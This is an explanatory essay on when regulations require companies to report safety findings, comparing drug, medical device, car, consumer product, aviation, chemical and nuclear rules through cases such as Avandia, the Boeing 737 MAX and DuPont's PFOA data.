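The concern about Avandia came from an aggregate finding. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007), Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials of the drug, most of which had too few heart attacks to reveal a difference in risk on their own. The odds of a heart attack were about 43% higher with Avandia than with the comparison treatments, though the margin of error ran from 3% to 98%. FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a fresh review of a large trial found no more heart attacks than with standard diabetes drugs.

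GSK had to include the data in its periodic reports whether or not they showed any harm, so omitting them was an offence regardless of who was right about the heart attacks. In this respect a periodic report is easier to enforce than an expedited one, which a company must file only if it judges that the data suggest a danger. But FDA cannot easily notice that a report omits a study the agency has never heard of, and GSK's omissions went on for about six years.

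### Device makers set their own baseline

EU law requires medical device companies to report a trend even if every event in it is minor. Article 88 of the 2017 medical device regulation applies to any "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The increase must also be able to significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk, and must have led, or be able to lead, to risks that are unacceptable given the benefits. Casus Consulting, a regulatory consultancy, gives the example of an adhesive patch that causes skin rashes more often than the manufacturer predicted in its documentation.

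Under Article 88, the manufacturer judges whether an increase is significant by comparing it with the "foreseeable" frequency of the incidents stated in its technical documentation and product information. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period (the length of time over which it counts incidents), and must record these choices in its surveillance plan. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft from the group of national regulators that coordinates EU device policy, points manufacturers to technical standards but lets them choose the technique that suits their data.

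These choices can determine whether a trend is ever reported. Suppose a company sells the same number of patches every month and normally gets 20 complaints of a rash. It switches to a cheaper glue, and complaints rise to an average of 30 a month. The company raises an alarm if the count is so high that a product performing at the stated baseline would reach it less than 5% of the time. (The example is invented, and the figures assume that the complaints are independent of each other.)

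| Stated baseline | Observation period | Count that raises an alarm | Chance that the new glue raises it in one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a month | One month | 29 | 60% |
| 20 a month | Three months | 74 | 96% |
| 25 a month | Three months | 91 | 47% |
| 30 a month | Three months | 107 | 4% |

With an honest baseline, the company will almost certainly detect the change within three months. If it had added a margin and set the baseline at 25, it would have about an even chance of missing the change each quarter. With a baseline of 30, it would have no more reason to report than if nothing had happened. A high baseline is not necessarily dishonest, since a company launching a new product has little data and may prefer to overstate the side effects.

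A monthly count can signal a problem after four weeks, but it produces more false alarms than a quarterly count because the company runs the test three times as often. A yearly count would almost certainly detect the effect of the new glue, but only after patients had used it for a year.

The baseline can also rise over time. If a new type of non-serious incident appears, the MDCG draft advises the manufacturer to analyse it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add its frequency to the technical documentation. From then on the incident counts as expected, and only a further increase would be a trend. This is reasonable if the first analysis was sound, but otherwise a fault present since launch becomes part of the standard for judging later faults.

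For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent certifier, known as a notified body, checks the manufacturer's system and at least a sample of its documentation. National regulators can also assess a trend report themselves and order changes, but only after the manufacturer has decided to send one. Article 88 sets no number of days for sending the report, although Article 87 gives manufacturers at most 15 days to report a serious incident.

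In the US, device manufacturers ordinarily have 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Under section 803.53 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, they have five working days once they become aware that a reportable event requires remedial action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". They may become aware of this from any information, "including any trend analysis", and the rule does not use a baseline.

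For example, a company that makes infusion pumps might send FDA a 30-day report each time a battery fails. One of its engineers plots the failures and finds that most occur after 18 months of use. Her manager sees the chart and realises that the company will have to replace the batteries in every older pump. The company then has five working days to send a report.

FDA's definition of "become aware" makes it harder for the company to delay. The deadline starts running when one employee who supervises technical or regulatory staff, or whose job includes handling adverse event reports, realises that action is necessary, even if senior management has not made a formal decision. The US trigger is narrower than the EU one in another way, however, because it requires at least one reportable event, so a rise in mild rashes would not meet it.

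### Quarterly counts from car makers

US car safety law requires manufacturers to send their counts to the regulator, which avoids the question of who sets the baseline. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers caused many fatal crashes. Under the resulting early-warning rules, companies that make at least 5,000 cars or light trucks a year for the US market must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

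The companies list each claim or notice alleging that a defect caused a death or injury. They also give the number of consumer complaints, property damage claims, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of faults from dealers, fleets and the company's own staff), broken down by model, model year and part of the vehicle. They must report how many vehicles they made, which lets NHTSA calculate rates and compare models.

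A manufacturer must send these figures even if it does not suspect a defect. If steering warranty claims for one model triple, NHTSA receives the number even if nobody at the company has noticed the increase. Under a similar rule, the regulator would have received reports of the wobbly kettle handles. A separate duty, with its own deadline, applies once the manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists.

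But the regulator then has to find the pattern, and NHTSA has not always done this well. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that NHTSA had not worked out what its statistical tests would show if there were no defect. Without that baseline, its staff could not reliably distinguish a real trend from random variation. The reporting categories are also broad, so a fault can be split between two of them and become harder to see. For example, a manufacturer might count a car that stalls because of a bad switch under either the electrical system or the engine.

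The system also depends on manufacturers to count correctly. Honda admitted that between 2003 and 2014 it had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury, which it attributed partly to data-entry and programming errors. In January 2015, it agreed to pay $70 million for these omissions and for failing to report certain warranty claims. Enforcement was fairly simple because NHTSA had only to show that the claims existed and that Honda hadn't reported them.

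### Three lawsuits in two years

Section 37 of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, which Congress added in 1990, uses a simpler trigger, a fixed count of lawsuits. A manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three lawsuits over death or grievous bodily injury involving the same product model end, within a set two-year period, in a settlement involving the manufacturer or a judgment for the plaintiff. The report is due within 30 days of the third settlement or judgment. In it, the manufacturer may deny that its product caused the harm.

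The trigger is easy to check. A company cannot plausibly dispute whether it has settled three lawsuits, as it might honestly dispute whether a rise in complaints is significant. It also cannot postpone the duty by deliberating, because the 30 days start on the date of a specific event.

It is also slow and somewhat arbitrary. A lawsuit over a burn from a space heater may take several years to settle, while the company keeps selling the heater. The two-year periods begin on 1 January of each odd-numbered year, so settlements in November 2026, December 2026 and January 2027 would not trigger a report by themselves, even though they fell within three months. Suits that the manufacturer wins do not count, and neither do claims it settles before the victim sues. A company therefore has some control over the count, though less than a device maker has over its baseline. Other reporting duties still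 apply, including one for defects that could create a substantial hazard.

A more basic problem is that a fixed count doesn't adjust for how many people use the product. Suppose a popular heater has sold ten million units and averages two qualifying lawsuits per two-year period. It has about a 32% chance of reaching the three that trigger a report. A niche heater that is ten times as dangerous per unit but has sold only 100,000 units averages 0.2 lawsuits, which gives it about a 0.1% chance. The safer heater is therefore roughly 300 times as likely to trigger a report.

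A statistical test can account for sales volume and can detect a problem among minor complaints long before anyone sues. But the company has to choose the baseline, the period, the method and what counts as significant, and any of these choices can delay or prevent a report. FDA's doubling rule fixed the size of the increase in advance but left companies to estimate the rate, so they were comparing unreliable figures with a clear threshold.

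Which approach works better depends on how common the event is without the product. If it is common, like the heart attacks in the arthritis trial, any fixed number will be too low for a widely used product or too high for a rarely used one. A small fixed number works well for rare events and doesn't require a baseline. EMA uses both approaches when it screens EudraVigilance. Its reviewers use statistics for most reactions, but they also give special attention to reports of conditions on a list of those that are serious and often caused by medicines, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, whatever the statistics show.

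## Aviation: occurrences, groups of occurrences and test findings

Aviation regulators rely mainly on lists of rare and serious events, such as an engine shutting down in flight. One event on the list is enough to require a report, so nobody has to set a baseline. But some dangers are patterns, like an airport where crews often approach too fast, and others appear only in tests. European law sets a deadline for reporting patterns. In the US, airlines share many of them voluntarily, and Congress strengthened the duty to disclose test findings only after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

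### Listed failures in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to report certain defects under section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that holds the approval for a design must report any failure, malfunction or defect in its product that it determines has resulted in one of 13 listed kinds of occurrence, such as a leak of flammable fluid near an ignition source or the complete loss of more than one hydraulic system. A defect does not have to be reported just because it is serious, according to a training sheet from ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair stations.

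The section also requires a company to report any defect that it determines *could* lead to a listed occurrence, even if the defect has not yet caused one, once the product has left the company's quality system. An aggregate finding or a test finding can therefore trigger a report. According to the FAA's advisory circular *AC 21-9B*, a manufacturer that catches the defect before the product leaves that system does not have to notify the agency.

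The company must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure occurred, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Like FDA's 15-day limit for drug trials, this limit starts only when the company reaches a conclusion, however long that takes.

Airlines have less room to deliberate because section 121.703 requires them to report the "occurrence or detection" of each listed failure, whether or not they know the cause. The list in LegalFix's *§ 121.703 Service difficulty reports* includes fires during flight, false fire warnings and several kinds of engine shutdown. Under a clause that FAA described in a 1995 notice, an airline must also report any other failure that in its opinion has endangered or may endanger an aircraft.

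These service difficulty reports are due within 96 hours, but an airline can have a full week. The 96 hours start at the end of a reporting day that runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., as in the parallel rule for certain other operators of large aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 125.409*. If a false fire warning sounds at 10 a.m. on Monday, the reporting day ends on Tuesday morning and the report is due on Saturday morning. Because the deadline falls on a weekend, the airline may send the report on the following Monday.

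When an aircraft is in the hangar for more than 72 hours, FAA accepts a report up to 96 hours after the aircraft is approved to fly again, according to ARSA. If mechanics find a crack on the first day of a six-week overhaul, FAA might not hear of it for more than six weeks. The cracked aircraft is safe on the ground in the meantime, but others of the same model are still flying, perhaps with the same crack.

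Neither section requires an airline to report that a failure has become more common. The FAA does receive some counts, because section 121.705, as it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires airlines to submit a monthly summary of engines removed early because of a fault and of flights interrupted by mechanical trouble that they did not have to report individually. The FAA then has to find any pattern itself, as the regulator does with car makers' quarterly figures.

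### From one report to a group of reports in Europe

Since November 2015, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has required airlines, airports, manufacturers and air traffic services in the EU to report occurrences. It defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so "if not corrected or addressed". This includes near misses. The duty to report begins with individuals, including pilots, mechanics, controllers, designers and baggage handlers.

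Suppose an autopilot disconnects without warning during an approach on 1 March. The captain has 72 hours to report the event to her airline, so she must do so by 4 March. If the airline's safety office recognises at once that the event is on the mandatory list, it has another 72 hours, until 7 March, to tell the national authority. (Organisations that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has certified report to EASA instead.)

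Under Article 13, the airline must also analyse the reports it collects in order to identify hazards linked to single occurrences or to "groups of occurrences". If the analysis reveals an actual or potential safety risk, the airline must send the authority any preliminary results and any action it plans to take within 30 days of the captain's report, by 3 April. The final results are due as soon as they are available and "in principle" within three months, by 4 June.

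The phrase about groups makes an aggregate finding reportable. A loose connector could explain a single autopilot disconnect, but if five aircraft have disconnects after receiving the same software update, the update is a likely cause. The airline has to report that conclusion even though it has already reported each disconnect.

But the 30 days run from the notification of "the occurrence", and a group of occurrences has several notification dates. Suppose the five reports arrived on 10 January, 2 February, 20 February, 14 March and 9 April, and an analyst spotted the connection on 20 April. If the period runs from the first report, the preliminary results were due on 9 February, when only two of the events had happened. If it runs from the last, they are due on 9 May. Only the later date is workable here, since a company can't analyse events that haven't happened. Each new report would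 then extend the deadline, but the authority can limit the delay because it already has the individual reports and may demand the analysis of any of them.

For a single occurrence, this is stricter than section 21.3 or the FDA rule. The deadline for the analysis starts with the captain's report, so any time the airline spends deliberating counts towards its 30 days. The first deadline is more flexible. According to EASA guidance, an organisation becomes aware of an occurrence when someone there identifies it as requiring a mandatory report. For a company that designs or builds aircraft, the 72 hours start when it identifies the unsafe condition, so they may not have started for a manufacturer that is still investigating.

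National authorities must also forward as soon as possible any safety matters, including patterns across events, that may concern another country or EASA. EASA's example is an analysis of air ambulance helicopters that reveals a number of high-risk events during landings in enclosed spaces. One hospital might have a single such event in years, and even a national authority might have only a few.

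The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that the regulation had produced more reports but apparently no better analysis. The EU's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a bigger increase than traffic growth would explain. National authorities complained that collecting and processing the reports left little time to analyse them. Many companies thought 30 days was too short for a preliminary analysis, and most thought three months was too short for a final one. But according to a text on EU Monitor, there is no evidence that companies generally miss the 30-day deadline.

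The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission thinks the regulation contributed to some extent but draws no firm conclusion, because other safety measures were in place and nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without the regulation.

### Patterns in routine flight data

Airlines can also find dangers that nobody reported. An airliner records its speed, height, engine power and many other measurements throughout each flight. In a flight-data monitoring programme, the airline copies the recordings and runs software that flags unusual values, such as a steep descent close to the ground, even if the crew noticed nothing wrong.

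A single flagged landing usually means little, so analysts look at rates. In an invented example, the software flags 2% of landings across Europe for steep descents, and ten airlines each land 60 times a quarter at the same mountain airport. Each airline would expect about one flagged landing there and finds three. Chance alone would produce three or more about one time in eight, so no airline has much reason to worry. But the ten airlines together have 30 flagged landings when they would expect 12, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 quarters. Something about the airport is probably causing the steep descents, but the airlines can only see this if they pool their data.

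Pilots have reason to dislike programmes that record every flight, since airlines could use the data to discipline them. Airlines therefore remove names and flight numbers before most analysts see the data. Often only one trusted person, sometimes from the pilots' union, can identify the pilots and ask them what happened.

In the US, airlines join voluntarily, but section 13.401 of Title 14 requires an airline with an approved programme to give the FAA aggregate data (summary statistics from many flights). In return, the FAA will not use the programme's data in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA therefore learns about trends that no rule on individual failures would reveal, but the section sets no deadline in days for reporting an alarming trend.

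European airlines must run a flight data monitoring programme for aircraft above 27 tonnes. EASA's guidance on the 72-hour reporting deadline also covers automated data. The 72 hours start when the person responsible for the analysis detects a reportable occurrence, so they do not start while a recording is unexamined. A trend made up of individually harmless landings may not be on the list of occurrences that airlines must report. If an analyst enters the trend in the airline's voluntary reporting system and it may involve a safety risk, the airline must report it to the regulator "in a timely manner", with no fixed deadline.

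The Commission and EASA are also building Data4Safety, a programme that will combine occurrence reports with flight recordings, air traffic data and weather data from across Europe. It could detect a problem like the one at the mountain airport without waiting for ten airlines to compare their reports.

### Limits of the protection

The European regulation protects people who report occurrences and anyone mentioned in a report. Employers may not penalise them for what a report contains, and authorities may not use reports to assign blame or liability. A state must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach of the law that it learns of only through a report.

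These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious and obvious disregard of risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility. A mechanic who forgets to tighten a bolt and reports it would normally not be punished, but one who skips an inspection to go home early and signs for it anyway could be. EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* explains that an authority may still suspend an honest reporter's licence or require more training if this is necessary for safety.

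These protections have a bigger gap in court. National criminal law takes precedence, so prosecutors in some countries may open a case based on a report. Once a formal accident investigation begins, the competent national authority may release reports if it decides the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. The regulation also leaves victims free to sue. The US promise on flight data is similarly limited because it binds the FAA but not an injured passenger's lawyers.

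States have been slow to do what the regulation requires. They had to agree in advance with their judicial authorities how to handle reports, but only seven had any such arrangement, according to the European Commission. Each state also had to designate a body to protect reporters. Few did, and the Commission opened infringement proceedings against a number of states. At an industry workshop in 2019, only 4 of 31 participants knew of such a body in their country.

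### Ten seconds in a simulator

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS activated when it should not have, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, who received an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

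In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond in about four seconds, in line with federal guidelines. The company noted the result in six internal reports over several years but never told the FAA or its customers, according to CBS News. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing changed neither the design nor the pilots' training in response.

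The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf, and four of these representatives at Boeing knew about the result. In a passage that AirInsight quotes, the committee says it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In 2013 another representative had agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that emphasising it would increase costs and lead to more certification and training work.

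Boeing did not have to disclose the result, because Section 21.3 applies to defects in products that have left the factory's quality system, and the 737 MAX did not carry passengers until 2017. Boeing and the FAA both later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee took this as proof that the regulations needed to be fixed. It called Boeing's silence inexcusable and said the case "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement" (quoted by Business Jet Traveler).

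The session gave Boeing good reason to test more pilots. A test pilot is probably better than most at diagnosing a strange fault, and this one took more than twice as long as the safety case assumed. But one slow response from one pilot is weak evidence about pilots in general, and Boeing later redesigned MCAS, so the session did not test the final version. The result would have met a standard of reasonable suspicion, though probably not one that requires a determination.

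Boeing was also slow to report a fault in aircraft already in service. A standard warning light that should have told pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, but the company told the FAA only after the first crash.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 created a new disclosure duty. FAA must require manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to submit the functions and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, can change the flight path without a command from the crew. This part of the duty is hard to avoid because it applies whether or not the manufacturer has decided that the system is dangerous.

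The Act also covers any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer anticipates, or has concluded, would have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. This trigger covers test findings and applies even before the aircraft has carried passengers. Manufacturers must also disclose newly discovered information that would materially change an earlier submission. A ten-second response would probably have changed a safety assessment that assumed four seconds, so this requirement could have applied even if Boeing had argued that "catastrophic" was its pilot's opinion and not the company's conclusion. The Act sets no deadline in days and leaves the timing to FAA.

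### Where the law is enough and where it needs trust

A legal duty to report works best when an event leaves evidence that the company does not control. If an engine shuts down over the Atlantic, the crew, the air traffic controllers and the mechanics who replace it all know. An airline that failed to report the shutdown would run a serious risk of being caught, as Honda did when it failed to report injury claims.

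If a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong height and corrects the mistake before anyone notices, the law may still require her to report it within 72 hours, though no authority could tell if she didn't. The preamble to the European regulation acknowledges that reporting depends on trust between the reporter and whoever receives the information, but in the Commission's evaluation, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to their reports after they sent them. The number of reports still rose. Most countries had done little by then to set up the promised protections, so clearer duties or employers' own policies may explain more of the rise than protection from prosecution does.

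Aggregate findings need both legal requirements and voluntary cooperation. European law requires airlines to record every flight and analyse their reports, but a law can't easily make analysts curious. Flight-data programmes also depend on pilots to explain what the recordings don't show, and pilots will do this only if they believe their explanations won't be used against them.

Boeing had little to gain by telling FAA, so trust was a poor basis for disclosure. A pilot who keeps quiet usually fears punishment, which a promise not to punish her can address. Boeing feared the cost of extra training and a longer certification, which the finding would have caused even if FAA had promised never to fine anyone. The safe harbours that some people propose for AI developers would have the same limit. Manufacturers must be required to disclose findings that could delay a profitable product, and the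 regulator needs some way to learn that the tests took place.

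## Chemicals and nuclear plants: reports triggered by studies and calculations

Boeing did not have to disclose its simulator result because the aircraft had not yet left the factory. But a US chemical company must report a worrying rat study even if the chemical has never left its laboratory, and a US nuclear plant's operator must report a mistake in its computer model of an accident that has never happened there. Chemical companies have to judge whether a study is worrying enough to report, while nuclear operators compare a change in a calculated temperature with a fixed number.

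### What chemical companies have to report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect on 1 January 1977. It requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They need not report information they know the EPA already has. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, a history by former officials, traces the duty to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

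EPA first proposed a looser trigger in 1977, under which companies would report information that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Many commenters doubted that the Act gave EPA the power to require this, and the final 1978 policy statement (archived in EPA, 2015) dropped the phrase. But the agency stressed that companies must report once evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that a substantial risk exists, which usually happens before the evidence proves it.

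Under the revised guidance from EPA (2003), companies should weigh how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and lasting incapacity, likelihood matters little because the agency treats the chemical's presence on the market as enough evidence of exposure. Companies may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits or the cost of restricting it.

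Reportable results can come from animal experiments, studies of disease in groups of people, or environmental monitoring. Where appropriate, they include preliminary results from unfinished studies. Before reporting results from test-tube experiments, companies may consider whether other evidence supports them. The evidence should reliably link the effect to the chemical, but it does not have to be conclusive.

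A pattern of findings can also be enough to require a report. In EPA's example, a group of exposed workers complain of dizziness. The symptom would be too mild to report alone, but it is reportable together with early experiments that suggest the chemical disrupts the nervous system.

Suppose a company feeds a new flame retardant to 50 rats and 11 develop liver tumours, compared with 2 of 50 untreated rats. If the chemical were harmless, 11 or more of the 13 tumours would fall in the treated group only about once in 140 experiments. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) told companies not to discount tumours because a study in mice found nothing or because nobody outside the laboratory had been exposed to the chemical. FDA's drug-trial rule is less strict, since it does not require companies to report organ damage at doses far above those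 people will receive.

Companies do not have to report what they read in scientific journals or US newspapers, or results that merely confirm a well-established effect of the chemical.

Pesticide makers have a parallel duty under section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. Once EPA has registered a pesticide, the company must submit any additional factual information it has about unreasonable adverse effects. If a company has to report a study under the pesticide law and does so within 30 days, it does not have to report it again under section 8(e).

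### Thirty days from the first person who understands the result

In its guidance, EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days after a company obtains the information. Until 2003 the agency allowed 15 working days. Companies must report emergencies such as dangerous spills by telephone as soon as they know of them. The duty to report is binding, though EPA explains in its answers to common questions that the guidance is not.

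A company obtains information as soon as any officer or employee who can appreciate its significance obtains it. If a toxicologist reads the results of a rat study on 1 March, EPA should have the report by 31 March, even if the company's managers don't discuss the results until April. In a drug trial, by contrast, FDA's 15 days start only when the sponsor reaches a determination.

The toxicologist also has a personal duty to report. The company can relieve her of it by setting up an internal procedure. She sends her finding to a named official, and the company tells her in writing whether it has informed EPA, so a manager who wants to withhold a study has to tell the person most likely to object. If the company hasn't informed EPA, it should also tell her that she has a legally protected right to do so herself.

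EPA estimated in 2003 that a first report takes 27 hours on average to prepare. The agency has received over 20,000 reports since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association.

### Late studies at $6,000 each

In enforcement cases around 1990, EPA found that some companies seemed to be discounting serious results after a "weight-of-the-evidence" review, in which they weighed a worrying study against everything else they knew. Some companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which EPA denied. In February 1991, EPA offered a one-time audit programme. A company that searched its files and handed over reportable studies would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total.

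The ordinary penalty was up to $25,000 for each day of delay. A company that had withheld an animal study for ten years could in theory owe about $91 million, but under the audit programme it would owe $6,000. EPA at first required participants to agree that every late study was a violation. It soon allowed them to neither admit nor deny this, according to an amended notice that EPA (2015) archived.

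Several companies paid the full $1 million, according to a memorandum on a later case that EPA (2013) posted online. Each must have submitted at least 67 late studies, or at least 167 if none concerned humans. Some may not have been reportable. The agreement protected a company only for the studies it submitted, so leaving out a doubtful one was risky. Once a company reached the cap, submitting more studies did not increase what it paid.

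EPA planned a second phase for data on contaminated water, soil and air. Companies asked so many questions about its contamination guidance that the agency reviewed the guidance and decided it needed clarifying. EPA suspended that part of the guidance in June 1991, spent years revising it, and ended the programme in May 1996 without a second phase.

### DuPont's unreported results on PFOA

Starting in 1951, DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that stays in the human body for years, to make Teflon-related products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. In 1987 it learned that drinking water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's guideline of one part per billion. Further tests confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.

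In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for known toxicological information about PFOA, as the plant's waste permit allowed. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 results. EPA learned of them only in March 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had found them while suing the company over contaminated drinking water.

EPA filed complaints in July and December 2004. During the negotiations, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which EPA found three unreported 1997 rat studies of related chemicals.

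In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) said this was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). DuPont admitted no liability, and its spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to the news report *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

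DuPont had withheld the 1981 results for 7,204 days, so the theoretical maximum penalty for those results alone was $183.8 million. The actual penalty was about 6% of that. EPA explained in its memorandum why it settled for so much less. No judge had ever awarded the daily maximum under section 8(e). If the judge had decided that the missing data did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's penalty policy would have reduced the figure to $6.1 million. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year limit on penalties applied. If it had won that argument, the maximum would have fallen to $16.6 million or the claim would have been barred.

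DuPont also disputed whether the results met the trigger. It had already given EPA similar data from laboratory animals, and it was prepared to argue that the human results merely confirmed the animal data and did not conclusively show a substantial risk. EPA considered the results highly significant because it had no other human data on whether PFOA passed from mother to fetus. EPA probably had the better argument, since section 8(e) does not require conclusive evidence. But DuPont had originally decided on its own not to report the results, and EPA might never have learned of them without Bilott's lawsuit.

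The audit programme hadn't revealed them either, although DuPont took part in it and settled with EPA in October 1996. An amnesty for late studies still relies on the company to decide which of its studies are reportable. The programme also weakened EPA's case over the drinking water, because years of amendments and waivers from the agency had left companies' duties unclear. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of one of these documents, and EPA accepted that it might recover no penalty for that count.

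The case did have some effect on other companies, as EPA received significantly more reports under section 8(e) after it filed the first complaint. EPA says it also used information from the settlement in later orders about drinking water near the plant. DuPont's own reporting problems continued. *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010), EPA's docket for another penalty case, includes a consent agreement that lists studies the company had designated as reportable under section 8(e).

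### A change of 50°F in a reactor model

A reactor's fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel would keep producing heat after the reactor shut down, and the cladding could overheat and break. Nobody can safely test this on a working reactor. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each operator therefore has to submit an evaluation of how well its emergency cooling would perform.

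*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (Title 10, Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.46) limits the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) at its hottest point. The operator must calculate this temperature for enough different pipe breaks to be confident of including the worst. It uses an evaluation model, which includes the computer programs, their built-in assumptions and the data the operator enters.

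An engineer might discover that a colleague entered the wrong flow rate for a pump. The operator must then estimate how much the error affects the calculated peak temperature. Under paragraph (a)(3), an error or change is *significant* if it moves the peak by more than 50°F (28°C) from the figure calculated with the last acceptable model. Smaller changes are also significant if their absolute values add up to more than 50°F.

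The operator must report a significant change to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis or taking other action. At least once a year, it must report all other changes that affect the temperature. The paragraph does not specify which event starts the 30 days.

If a correction raises the calculated peak temperature above 2,200°F, the operator must also propose immediate steps to meet the standard, and the correction is a reportable event under other sections of the regulations.

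### Thirty degrees up, twenty-five down

In a hypothetical case, a plant's last acceptable model gives a peak temperature of 2,000°F. Its engineers find in March that the model overestimated how quickly the fuel loses heat, and in September that it underestimated the flow of emergency cooling water.

| Correction | Calculated peak | Net change | Sum of sizes | When the operator must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
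| March: +30°F | 2,030°F | +30°F | 30°F | In the annual report |
| September: −25°F | 2,005°F | +5°F | 55°F | Within 30 days |

After the second correction, the calculated peak is 5°F higher than before and still 195°F below the limit. If the rule used the net change, the operator could wait for the annual report.

Section 50.46 gives no reason for adding the sizes of the changes, but the sum of 55°F is a better indication of how far NRC can rely on the model than the net change of 5°F. The model contained two unnoticed errors that happened to nearly cancel out. They might not do so for a different pipe break, and the next error might raise the temperature further.

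The gap between the sum of the error sizes and the net change widens as errors accumulate. Suppose the engineers find ten errors over several years, each of 10°F and equally likely to raise or lower the peak. The sum passes 50°F at the sixth error. After all ten, the net change would be more than 50°F in either direction only about 11% of the time. Adding the sizes also removes the temptation for an operator that has just found a 45°F increase to look for a correction in the other direction before it finds another increase.

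The 50°F test measures how much a plant's calculated peak temperature changes, not how close it is to the 2,200°F limit. A plant with a calculated peak of 1,500°F has to report a 55°F increase within 30 days, even though it is still more than 600°F below the limit. A plant at 2,140°F that found a 45°F increase would be only 15°F below the limit, but it could wait for the annual report if it had no earlier changes to add.

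### Judgement and numbers

The nuclear trigger is much easier to enforce than the chemical one. A change of 55°F is clearly over the 50°F threshold, while DuPont could argue about whether its 1981 results supported a conclusion of substantial risk. The nuclear operator estimates the size of each change itself and may be tempted to keep the estimate just under 50°F, but NRC would still receive that estimate in the annual report and could question it. Section 8(e) does not require an annual report of studies that a company considers harmless, so if the company is wrong about one, EPA may never see it.

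Section 50.46 also requires every operator to do the calculation. Section 8(e) covers only information that a company obtains, so a company that never tests its flame retardant on rats has no tumour findings to report.

A numerical trigger covers only the danger its drafters had in mind. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, a proposed rule, responded to research that had identified new ways for cladding to become brittle in this kind of accident. Such a discovery might mean that cladding could fail at temperatures the existing limit allows, but it would not trigger a report under the 50°F test because it would not change the calculated temperature. The regulations still contained the 2,200°F limit in July 2026. Part 21 of the same title, a separate rule on defects in nuclear plants, leaves more to judgement and may cover some of what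 the temperature test misses.

Section 8(e) can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, because it applies to any substantial risk. When Congress passed the Act in 1976, nobody had yet shown that PFOA passes from a mother to her baby, so Congress could not have set a numerical limit on the amount.

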